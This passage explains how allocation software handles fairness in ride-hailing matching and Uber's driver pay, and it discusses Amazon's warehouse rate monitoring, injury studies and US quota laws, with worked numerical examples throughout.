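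In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) raise a different objection, using the example of software that assigns pupils to schools. They argue that when resources are limited, satisfying individual preferences as far as possible may hold back social justice. *WeBuildAI* partly avoids this by asking participants what is best for everyone, but they may still favour themselves. Lee and colleagues consider manipulation virtually impossible, because each model takes part in many decisions that nobody can foresee. But a pantry in a poor district could help itself on every donation, without foreseeing any of them, by putting all its weight on poverty. With 3 votes out of 100 it would gain little, but several such pantries together could gain more.

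Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, question whether collecting people's preferences amounts to participatory design, and propose ten axes for judging how fully people take part.

### Preferences about the objective itself

In most allocation software, people say what they want and the designer decides how to combine their answers. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose asking people about the objective as well. In their main example, people care about inequality as well as about what they receive. If *u*ᵢ is the benefit to person *i*, the program gives that person the value

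*v*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *α*ᵢ × (how far others are ahead of *i*, on average) − *β*ᵢ × (how far *i* is ahead of others, on average)

and maximises the sum of these values. Each person reports their own *α* and *β*, so somebody who doesn't mind inequality can set both close to zero.

Suppose two pantries share 11 crates of food. The first gets 6 units of benefit from each crate and the second gets 5. A program that maximises total benefit gives everything to the first pantry, for a total benefit of 66. If both pantries report an *α* of 0.2 and a *β* of 0.1, the gap of 66 between them reduces the value of this allocation by 0.3 × 66, to 46.2. Giving five crates to the first pantry and six to the second provides 30 units each, so there is no gap and the value is 60. A program that takes account of inequality therefore chooses the second allocation, even though its total benefit is 6 units lower.

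Shirali and colleagues prove that the proportional loss in total benefit grows at most linearly with people's dislike of inequality, and does not depend on how many people take part. A single person can lose much more. For example, the first pantry's benefit falls from 66 to 30, and the worst individual loss can grow with the number of participants in large groups.

The designer still decides which objectives people can express a preference about. The method also adds one pantry's benefit to another's, so it has to measure benefits on a common scale, which the Borda count does not require. A pantry that expects to receive little could exaggerate its dislike of being behind. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to get people to report their preferences truthfully.

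## Ride-hailing: dividing income and waiting between drivers, passengers and the platform

A ride-hailing platform such as Uber, like the Pittsburgh charity, matches requests with people who can drive to them. But its software assigns trips without a human dispatcher, many drivers live on what they earn from the trips, and the platform keeps part of the fare. Passengers want a short wait, drivers want well-paid trips with little unpaid time between them, and the platform wants revenue.

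### Matching in batches

The simplest rule sends the nearest free car to each passenger as soon as the request arrives. Suppose driver 1 is two minutes from passenger P and three from passenger Q, while driver 2 is three minutes from P and nine from Q. If P's request arrives first, driver 1 goes to P and Q waits nine minutes for driver 2, for a total wait of eleven minutes. A program that holds P's request for a few seconds, until Q's arrives, can send driver 2 to P and driver 1 to Q, for a total of six minutes.

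Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, use one-minute batches to imitate what companies do. In ride-pooling, several passengers can share a car. For each batch, the program looks for the matches with the highest total score under two hard constraints: every driver gets one set of new passengers, which may be empty, and no request goes to more than one driver. The score of a match is

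gain from the match + 0.9 × estimated value of the drivers' situation afterwards

The second part makes the program account for what happens after a trip, so a trip that ends at a busy station can rank above an equally profitable one that ends in a quiet suburb.

The designer decides what the software counts as a gain. *Balancing the Tradeoff between Profit and Fairness in Rideshare Platforms* (Nanda, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier research in which programs maximise total profit, minimise passengers' waiting time, or combine the two. Like the simple sums in hospital rostering, these goals take no account of how income is divided among drivers.

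### Fares and drivers' pay

Matching determines which driver gets a trip, while pricing determines what the passenger pays and what the driver receives. When Uber started in the United Kingdom, fares depended on time and distance, and the company kept a fixed 20 per cent of each fare, later 25 per cent. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gave drivers and the platform a common interest, because a higher fare raised both their incomes in proportion.

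In early 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London. Software now sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the locations, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Under the old rule, raising a £20 fare to £24 would have raised the driver's pay from £15 to £18. With separate prices, Uber can charge £24, still pay £15 and keep £9, or 37.5 per cent of the fare.

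Uber made a similar change in many American cities in 2022. According to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), drivers could now see the pay and destination before accepting a trip, as they had been asking to. Uber said longer trips would pay less and shorter ones more. Some drivers said they mostly earned less.

Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the focus of its pricing software was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. A platform can use records of which trips a driver accepts to find trips the driver likes, but also to work out the lowest pay the driver will take.

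### The price of fairness

Dividing income more equally can reduce the total. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis, who work in operational research, gave this loss a name in a 2011 paper, "The Price of Fairness". It is the share of the best possible total that a fair solution gives up:

price of fairness = (best total − total under the fair rule) / best total

Suppose Ann and Ben are driving, and one passenger wants a 12-kilometre trip and another wants a 4-kilometre trip. A driver's gain is the length of the trip minus the unpaid distance to the pick-up.

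| Match | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Total | Distance to pick-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the long trip, Ben the short one | 12 − 1 = 11 | 4 − 1 = 3 | **14** | 2 km |
| Ann takes the short trip, Ben the long one | 4 − 2 = 2 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 11 | 5 km |

Suppose Ann has already gained 10 today and Ben only 2 in the same number of hours. A program that maximises the total gives Ann the long trip, which takes her to 21 and Ben to 5. A program that equalises incomes gives Ben the long trip, which takes Ann to 12 and Ben to 11. This reduces the drivers' combined gain from the two trips from 14 to 11, so the price of fairness is 3/14, or about 21 per cent. The passengers also wait longer because the cars have further to come.

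As with nurses' rosters, it matters whether the program measures equality at each decision or over a longer period. Suppose the two drivers start the day with equal earnings and the same pair of requests comes up twice. If the program picks the more equal match each time, Ben gets both long trips, because giving him the long trip creates a gap of 7 rather than 8. He ends with 18 and Ann with 4. If the drivers take turns instead, Ann ends with 13 and Ben with 12. Their total is 25 out of a possible 28, so the loss of income falls to 11 per cent. *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (2024) makes the same criticism of programs that equalise incomes within each short run of requests.

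### Equal income per hour

Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, let a program treat drivers unequally on any one trip, provided that over time

total gain of driver *i* / active time of driver *i*

comes out the same for everyone. They divide by active time because equalising total income penalises long hours. In their simulation of that rule, the longer a driver worked, the less each hour brought in.

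The data came from an app-based taxi company in a large Asian city and covered 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs in one month of 2016. The company had always sent the nearest free taxi. The lower-earning half of the drivers earned 28 per cent of the income, and the bottom tenth earned almost nothing. There were far more taxis than passengers, with between 200 and 650 drivers available and never more than 75 jobs at once. This kept passengers' waits short, but drivers were busy only about a fifth of the time.

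Sühr and colleagues reran the month with other rules. One gave the first choice of passenger to the driver with the lowest gain per active hour. Others used a weighted sum:

minimise *λ* × inequality among drivers + (1 − *λ*) × inequality among passengers

The data did not identify passengers, so the program treated each one as new, and the second term came down to keeping pick-up distances short. These are the results compared with sending the nearest taxi:

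| Rule | Drivers' total gain | Inequality of gain per active hour | Distance to pick-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with lowest hourly gain chooses first | −42% | −97% | +194% |
| Weighted sum, hourly gain, *λ* = 0.5 | +1% | −1% | −4% |
| Weighted sum, hourly gain, *λ* = 1 | −3% | +444% | +13% |
| Weighted sum, total gain, *λ* = 1 | +0.3% | −7% | −1% |

The first rule almost eliminated inequality, but it reduced total utility by about 42 per cent and raised the typical distance from car to passenger from 1 kilometre to nearly 4. Sühr and colleagues emphasise the second rule, which beat the nearest-taxi rule on every measure but reduced hourly inequality by less than 1 per cent. The last rule reduced inequality more without lowering total utility, though most of the inequality remained. The shorter pick-ups may have been luck, since they depended on where drivers happened to end up.

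The third rule's only goal was to equalize drivers' hourly gains, but it made them far more unequal. The program measured each driver's shortfall from the highest hourly gain anyone had reached. When a driver with a very high figure logged off, that figure remained the target, even though nobody could reach it. The program could reduce the shortfall most easily by giving trips to newcomers, since one trip raises a two-hour average much more than a hundred-hour one, so drivers with long hours got almost nothing. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with those who are currently free.

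Another approach adds a bonus to the ordinary score of each match. The method in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) amounts to

new score = old score + *δ* × (average income − this driver's income) × value of the trip

where *δ* is the weight on fairness. It resembles the personal weights that hospitals can give to nurses whose requests they have often refused. A driver above the average gets a negative bonus, but one version of the method drops this penalty and only helps those below the average.

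Dividing income more equally among drivers can also raise their average income. Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, simulated a rule that assigns trips based on drivers' earnings so far as well as their distance from the passenger. In an imaginary city where most trips led outwards, the rule increased average income because it brought back drivers stranded on the outskirts. A platform may also have a reason to prefer such a rule. Sühr and colleagues argue that drivers who earn too little switch to a competitor, and that passengers then wait longer.

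### Guarantees for profit and fairness

Simulations show how a rule performs on one set of data. Nanda and colleagues, and Xu and Xu (2020) in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, prove a minimum level of performance for their programs in any city that fits their assumptions. They assume that the platform knows from past records how often each type of request arrives, and that it must handle each request before seeing the next.

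Both programs first calculate two plans, one that maximises profit and one that maximises fairness. When a request arrives, the program follows the profit plan with probability *α* and the fairness plan with probability *β*. The two probabilities add up to at most 1. The guarantees are shares of a benchmark, which is an upper limit on what a planner who knew every request in advance could achieve:

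| | Nanda and colleagues | Xu and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Peak hours, when drivers are scarce | Off-peak hours, when passengers are scarce |
| Measure of fairness | Lowest share of requests served in any group of passengers | Fewest trips, relative to capacity, in any group of drivers |
| Guaranteed share of best profit | 0.37 × *α* | 0.46 × *α* |
| Guaranteed share of best fairness | 0.37 × *β* | 0.46 × *β* |
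| Both, if *α* = *β* = 0.5 | 18% | 23% |
| Proved limit | The two shares add up to at most 63%, for programs that fix their probabilities in advance | The two shares add up to at most 100%, and neither exceeds 51% |

Xu and Xu consider passengers who cancel because of a driver's race, age or gender, and these cancellations also explain the limit of 100 per cent. Suppose that passengers accept every driver in group A but cancel on 99 out of 100 drivers in group B, and that the platform can offer each passenger only one driver. If it sends 100 requests to group A, it gets 100 trips. To give both groups the same number of trips, it must send about 99 requests to group B and one to group A, which produces about two trips in all, or 98 per cent fewer. A request used for one goal can't be used for the other, so a program that reaches 70 per cent of the best profit can reach at most 30 per cent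 of the best fairness.

In a case like this, fixing the problem by changing the matching formula loses many trips. Xu and Xu note that passengers could see a driver's name and photo and cancel free of charge for two minutes. A platform that made such cancellations harder might lose far fewer trips than one that changed its matching to avoid them.

Both teams tested their programs on New York taxi records from 31 January 2013, Nanda and colleagues on the evening rush and Xu and Xu on a quieter hour in the afternoon. The records did not include anyone's race, so the researchers assigned it artificially and assumed how often each group would accept the other. The programs did better than their guarantees, but in Xu and Xu's test, a simple rule that always offered the trip to the group with the lowest rate of matches seemed to do best on fairness. Their measure of fairness counts trips, not pay,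 so two groups could score as equal even if one got all the short trips.

### Changing the objective or sharing the income

Raman and colleagues tried four objective functions on New York taxi data from 2016: the number of passengers served, total income, and two that combined income with fairness. The one for drivers was

maximise total income − *λ* × variance of drivers' incomes

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it grows as incomes spread out. With 50 drivers, this objective served more passengers than the others, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. Raman and colleagues think the program kept incomes close together by choosing shorter trips, which left time for more of them. With 200 drivers there were too few short trips for this to work, and maximising the number of passengers did better.

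Drivers' incomes moved closer together, but they also fell at all levels, and no objective raised the pay of the lowest earners above what they got when the program maximised passengers. The formula allows this because variance falls when the best-paid drivers lose income, even if nobody else gains.

Raman and colleagues therefore also tried leaving the matching unchanged and redistributing the income afterwards. Each driver keeps a fraction *r* of their earnings and pays the rest into a pool. The pool goes to drivers whose retained earnings fall short of their Shapley value, in proportion to the shortfall. A driver's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average amount by which total income rises when that driver joins, taken over every order in which the drivers could join.

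In their example, drivers 1 and 2 can both serve a $10 trip, and drivers 2 and 3 can both serve a $5 trip. If driver 1 joins first, total income rises by $10, but if driver 1 joins last, it does not rise at all, because the other two can already serve both trips. Averaged over all six orders, driver 1's value is $5.83. (The paper prints $5, but its own figures give $5.83.) Suppose that driver 1 gets the $10 trip, driver 3 gets the $5 trip and driver 2 gets nothing:

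| Driver | Earnings | Value | Final pay if *r* = 0.9 | Final pay if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $5.83 | $9.00 | $5.83 |
| 2 | $0 | $5.83 | $1.50 | $5.83 |
| 3 | $5 | $3.33 | $4.50 | $3.33 |

Total income stays at $15, so the price of fairness is zero as long as drivers work as hard as before. They might work less hard if everyone received the same amount, but here pay still depends on value. In the simulation with *r* at 0.9, a driver whose value doubled received about 80 per cent more on average. The better-paid drivers fund the whole scheme, with no contribution from the platform.

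### An audit of Uber's pay

All these methods divide income among drivers, but dynamic pricing can change how much of the fare drivers receive. Binns and colleagues studied this with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers obtain their data. Drivers authorised it to use their legal right to a copy of the data Uber held on them. Each reply from Uber contained 40 to 45 files, and the researchers often had to match payments to trips by time. They collected data on more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure.

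| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour on a job or driving to one | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it, adjusted for inflation but not for fuel, insurance and other costs. The first row uses the definition of working time that British courts upheld in 2021, and the second uses Uber's, which leaves out waiting. Pay fell by 14 per cent on the first definition and 3 per cent on the second, so most of the drop came from longer waits between jobs. Judging by these figures, drivers were on jobs for about 60 per cent of their time before the change and 53 per cent after it.

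Uber does not pay drivers while they wait, so adding drivers costs it little and gets passengers a car sooner. One driver in the study said customers credited AI for quick pick-ups when the real reason was the number of drivers "just sitting around". If so, passengers wait less because drivers wait more, as at the Asian taxi company.

The mean share did not change, as Uber had said, but drivers as a group may still have received less than 75 per cent of the money. Suppose the platform keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare. Its mean share is 25 per cent, yet it keeps £17 out of £50, which is 34 per cent. Binns and colleagues found that Uber likewise took a larger share of higher fares, and more than 50 per cent on some trips. On other trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

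The researchers calculate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70. This comparison is weaker than the one for pay, because the earlier period, from January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic, and the researchers mention no adjustment for inflation, which was high between the two periods. They also report that passengers pay higher fares than before.

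Of the 114 drivers who drove throughout the two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Drivers also lost some of their knowledge of which trips pay well. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but one trained on trips from 2022 failed completely for 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips worked for 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber doesn't change it again.

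Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused all of this. Demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and drivers who ask an advocacy group for their data may be unhappier than most. The changes in Uber's share are easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because the share could not vary from trip to trip under the old rule.

### Uber's reply and the dispute over its share

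Uber rejected the study. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025), a spokesperson says the company does not recognise the figures. The spokesperson also says that British drivers earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that every driver gets a weekly summary of how fares were split. The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and said drivers see what a trip could pay before accepting it.

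These replies do not contradict the main finding. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours. A driver who sees the pay for a trip still does not know the fare, and a weekly average does not show which trips Uber takes the most from. Uber has the records for all of its roughly 100,000 British drivers and could publish hourly pay using both definitions.

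Estimates for the United States differ even more. *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025), by the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, cites a Columbia Business School study that put Uber's share at about 32 per cent when upfront pricing began and 42 per cent by the end of 2024. In 2026 Len Sherman of the same school found that Uber's share had passed 50 per cent in some cities, according to *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026). Sherman's data covered about 50,000 trips but only three drivers.

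Uber puts its own share at around 20 per cent. It gave that figure in a reply to Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation whose volunteers had checked fares for identical trips at nearly the same moment and found a median gap of 42.4 per cent between the highest and lowest prices. Consumer Reports had also estimated Uber's share. Uber objected that the test put riders and drivers in the same room, which made drivers' pay look unusually low because pay depends partly on the distance to the pick-up. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Binns and colleagues note that Uber subtracts passenger discounts and outside fees from its share in its weekly figures for British drivers, whereas they do not.

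### From simulations to working platforms

Sühr, Nanda, Raman, the Xus and their colleagues tested their methods on past records or in simulations, where prices followed a fixed rule. The audit observed a working system but could not change it. The research therefore does not show what would happen if a platform that sets pay trip by trip added a term for drivers' incomes to its matching formula. Such a term could equalise drivers' paid kilometres per hour while the pricing software set different rates per kilometre for different drivers.

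Some proposals therefore target pricing. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, wants a ban on dynamic pricing, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Trades Union Congress report calls for ban on dynamic pricing*. In Seattle, Drivers Union considers a 20 per cent cap on the platform's share of fares in *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025). The union calculates that the average Uber fare could fall from $37.07 to $30.01 with drivers still receiving the state's minimum pay. By these figures, Uber now keeps about 35 per cent. Passengers would get the whole saving, and the calculation leaves out any response from Uber, such as dropping its least profitable trips.

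A cap would again tie the driver's pay to the fare, but it would not shorten the unpaid waits that account for most of the fall in British drivers' hourly pay. A minimum rate for every hour logged in, including waiting, would address those waits more directly. Agreements at the Chinese platforms Didi and T3 contain clauses on minimum hourly pay. If a platform had to pay drivers while they waited, idle drivers would be a cost in its objective function, giving it a reason to limit how many drivers it keeps on the road.

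## Amazon warehouses: the work rate and limits on it

Unlike Uber, which pays its drivers nothing while they wait, Amazon pays its warehouse staff by the hour, even for minutes in which they handle no goods. Its software records those minutes and the number of items each person handles. Amazon calls its large warehouses fulfilment centres. Workers there "stow" goods on shelves, "pick" the items customers have ordered, and pack them. In many centres, robots carry the shelves to the workers.

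### From scans to warnings

A worker logs in by scanning a badge and then scans almost every item, shelf and container they touch. The software uses the times of these scans to calculate how fast the person is working. The fullest account of the measures is the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, which Bernie Sanders then chaired:

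| Measure | What it records | Examples from workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Items handled per hour | Up to 350 for stowing, 450 for picking and 600 for sealing small packages by machine |
| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | 13 for one worker, 7 for another |
| Unknown idle time | Time logged out or inactive without a valid reason | 48 minutes in one morning, mostly toilet breaks |

An average of 13 seconds between scans is about 277 items an hour. That worker's average included time he spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a broken machine.

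Amazon denies having "fixed quotas". In its response to the Senate report, it says it bases expectations on what the team at each site achieves, adjusted for factors such as the season. But committee staff who toured a centre in Maryland saw a whiteboard listing rates for particular jobs, and a worker elsewhere photographed a similar one.

Each week, Amazon compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5 per cent may receive a warning, and repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this is very rare. In a building with 400 pickers, 20 are always in the slowest 5 per cent, however fast everyone works. In 2020 Amazon warned these workers only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee does not know whether this condition still applies, and the system is much harsher without it.

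Workers receive separate warnings for idle time. The worker with 48 idle minutes said he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

### What workers say about the numbers

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 workers from 16 centres in 12 American states. Several said the rate misrepresents their work, because a bulky item counts the same as a small one and the rate falls when a conveyor belt breaks down. Jobs such as training colleagues or restocking stations involve few scans, so workers appear idle unless somebody enters those jobs by hand.

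Managers can correct these errors, but workers said getting a correction depended partly on being on good terms with the manager. Some workers also suspected managers of editing records to improve their own figures. One interviewee said reaching 99.6 per cent of the rate still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. Another, who had helped run a picking team, tried to give people a mix of tasks but on busy days forgot and left someone picking for ten hours.

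Some workers had found ways to raise their recorded rate or lengthen a break slightly without the software detecting it. Cheon and Erickson recruited from online forums, which may attract people with complaints, and most interviewees were in their twenties. But *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems at warehouses in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom. Close monitoring increased stress there, and workers had little or no say in the choice of technology.

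### Project Soteria

Amazon began an internal study called Project Soteria in 2020, after injury rates in its warehouses fell 40 per cent below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. In March that year, the company had stopped monitoring work rates, paused warnings for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid leave. The project team analysed data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible causes of the fall.

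The team concluded that pausing the warnings had helped. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. The team attributed this to stress and fear of dismissal, but some of these workers may have slowed down because they were already in pain. The team also estimated that each extra 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the chance of a reported injury by 15 per cent.

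The team proposed keeping the pause and testing more generous leave. According to its August 2020 report, senior managers rejected the proposal and asked for ways to reduce injuries without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries. The owners' interest in output and customers' interest in fast delivery thus both limited the safety measures managers would consider. Amazon resumed the warnings that October for the slowest 3 per cent, and later raised the share to 5 per cent.

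The team next calculated how to "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. As with a hospital's cap on refused requests, going further below the limit does not count as an improvement. The team calculated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without increasing injuries, but only if Amazon made several other changes, including full staffing and over 600 per cent more unpaid time off.

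In 2021 the team tested job rotation at one warehouse for about three months. Strain injuries halved among pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another task. The average picking rate fell from 300 to 260 at first, but was above 300 by the end. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made this programme permanent, although the company has said publicly that it uses some form of rotation.

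The team later proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each robot delivered the next shelf. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries. People averaging 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people averaging 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury. It recommended against the trial, and Amazon dropped it.

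Core AI's comparison doesn't show whether a higher target causes injuries, because skilled workers may be both faster and safer, and injured workers slow down. To find out, Amazon would need to know what happens when the same person has to speed up. Core AI had no data on the rates Amazon expected and could not follow individuals over time. It acknowledged in its report that high targets might make people rush and get hurt.

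### Project Elderwand

Project Elderwand, from about 2021, studied how many times a picker can repeat the same movement before the strain on the lower back becomes too great. It set an upper limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 items, and at some sites they exceeded 3,000.

The project estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of strain injuries by 19.1 per cent. Picks would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. The project also estimated that each extra 100 items in a shift raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. At that rate, the limit would reduce risk by only about 3 to 4 per cent. The case for a limit is reasonable, but these figures leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

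The team wanted software to enforce the limit by withholding tasks from anyone working too fast until they had taken a break. Amazon approved a small trial to see whether this would disrupt operations. The team said the trial would be too small to show any effect on injuries. Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective, but a company witness testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit. The trial therefore did not test the limit itself, which Amazon could have applied by lowering the rates it expected of workers.

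Amazon did make another change to its software, which now directs staff to pick and stow goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height. The company says this reduced cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 per cent and on the shoulder by 7 per cent. Such a change can protect workers without slowing them down.

Amazon calls Soteria unsound and says it never used the study. It also points out that a judge in Washington state, after hearing six weeks of evidence, ruled that the state had not proved the pace of work hazardous and cancelled its citations. The company says this ruling was upheld on appeal. The ruling is a serious setback for the committee's case, although a failure to prove a hazard does not show that the work is safe. The criticism of Soteria's methods also came after the 2020 decisions to reject its proposals, for which the documents the committee obtained gave business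 reasons.

The committee's evidence also has weaknesses. Nearly 500 workers sent in their stories, and injured workers had more reason to do so. Amazon supplied only 285 documents, so the committee had to reconstruct much of the history from references in later reports.

### Injury rates

American employers report injuries that need more than first aid, and officials use these reports to calculate a yearly rate per 100 full-time workers. The Senate HELP Committee calculated from these records that Amazon's warehouses had an injury rate 31 per cent above the industry average in 2023, and nearly twice that of warehouses run by other firms. The worst site, in Spokane, Washington, had 27 injuries per 100 workers.

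Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, because the buildings it includes average 1,400 employees. This comparison accounts for size, but Amazon's own buildings probably make up much of that group, which would bring the benchmark closer to Amazon's own rate.

The company also reports that its American injury rate fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries became faster, and argues that speed therefore can't be causing injuries. But it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, not to people working harder, so the trend doesn't show what a higher work rate does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports a third consecutive annual fall in the national figures, but these cover all private employers.

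### When only one task is easy to measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses", a paper that models jobs combining several tasks. Because a worker's attention is limited, a strong reward for a task the employer can measure well draws effort away from tasks the employer measures badly. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging pupils' curiosity.

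Suppose that a picker has eight units of attention an hour to divide between speed and care, such as bending at the knees. The first unit of care is worth 5 to her because it prevents the most pain, and further units are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each unit of speed is worth *w*, which is higher when slowness is more likely to bring a warning. She spends a unit on care only if it is worth more than *w*. The firm gains 3 from each unit of speed, and its gain from care depends on how much injuries cost it:

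| *w* | Units of care | Units of speed | Firm's gain if each unit of care saves it 4 | Firm's gain if each unit of care saves it 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | **29** | 19 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 20 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 6 | 26 | **22** |

If injuries are expensive for the firm, it does best with weak pressure for speed, even though it can measure speed perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom likewise concluded that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay when an important part of the job is hard to measure. But if the worker bears most of the cost of an injury, strong pressure is more profitable for the firm.

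Injuries fell in 2020, when Amazon stopped penalising slowness. This is consistent with the model, although the pandemic changed much else at the time. Other features of the warehouses fit the model less well. The committee found that workers got no bonus or promotion for a high rate, so the pressure comes mainly from the threat of warnings and is strongest for people near the cut-off. Amazon also measures safety to some extent by counting injuries, but one person's injuries are too rare to show how carefully they worked on a particular day.

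The biggest difference between the model and the warehouses is that repetition can injure even careful workers. Measuring care better would solve the problem in the model, but a warehouse worker who picks 3,000 items with perfect technique still makes far more movements than Elderwand's limit allows. That worker needs to pick fewer items, which could mean a lower target, more staff or a change of task.

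### Quota laws

California passed the first American law on warehouse quotas in 2021. According to the *AB 701 Legislative Report* from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, the law applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across several in the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalty for missing it. Workers who believe a quota has kept them from taking a break or made them violate safety rules can request records of their own work speed for the past 90 days.

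The law sets hard constraints on the target. It forbids any quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including reasonable time to walk there) or following health and safety rules. Employers may not punish anyone for missing such a quota.

For example, a picker who can safely handle one item every 12 seconds, or 300 an hour, can make 2,700 picks in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Two ten-minute trips to the toilet reduce this to 2,600, or about 289 an hour. Under California's law, a quota of 300 would therefore be unlawful, but one of 280 would not. The 12-second figure is hard to establish because the law does not set a maximum number of items, so an employer can argue that a worker can safely pick an item in 11 seconds.

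New York's 2022 law similarly requires written quotas and protects meal, rest and toilet breaks. Another New York law, in force since 2025, requires large warehouse employers to assess jobs for the risk of strain injuries and to reduce that risk. Minnesota's 2023 law also protects prayer breaks, and requires the state to investigate when a site's or employer's injury rate is at least 30 per cent above the industry average. Amazon's national rate in 2023 was just above that threshold. Washington and Oregon have passed quota laws too, and *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, by the employment law firm Littler, describes Rhode Island as the newest state to join them.

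### Enforcement up to 2026

California's labour commissioner received 168 complaints in the law's first year. Of these, 93 alleged that quotas kept workers from meeting safety standards and 87 that quotas kept them from using the toilet. The office wrote to 1,105 employers, and 361 replied. By December 2022, investigators had visited 654 employers. But in June 2024 the commissioner spoke of nearly 100 on-site visits since 2022, according to CalMatters (2024). The two figures may cover different kinds of visit. CalMatters was still waiting for enforcement details it had requested that January.

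The largest known case came in May 2024, when California fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses east of Los Angeles. 404 Media reports that the state counted 59,017 violations at $100 each, all for failing to give workers written quotas. Amazon replied that it has no quotas because it compares workers with their peers. The state answered that the law covers any work that people must do at a set speed or face discipline.

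The dispute matters because a ranking is harder to disclose than a fixed number. Amazon can identify the slowest 5 per cent only after the week's work is done. It could still publish the rule and recent cut-offs, which would give workers some idea of how fast they must work to avoid a warning.

KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that nearly 3,000 workers were affected and that Amazon had appealed. The fine comes to about $2,000 per worker, but less than an hour and a half of Amazon's 2023 profit, which the Senate committee put at $36.9 billion. It concerned only disclosure, so the state did not have to decide whether the pace itself was lawful.

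Federal inspectors have addressed the pace more directly, recommending fewer repetitions and more breaks at several Amazon warehouses. But the maximum fine was just over $16,000 per serious violation, and, as with the fair-workweek laws, a company may pay a small penalty rather than change its practices.

In October 2026, unions and community groups were still asking New York State to investigate alleged safety violations by Amazon. The Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026) announced their letter to the labour department. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that union members at one New York warehouse, who say Amazon ignored state safety laws, have won a state investigation.

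## Chinese delivery platforms: collective bargaining over algorithms

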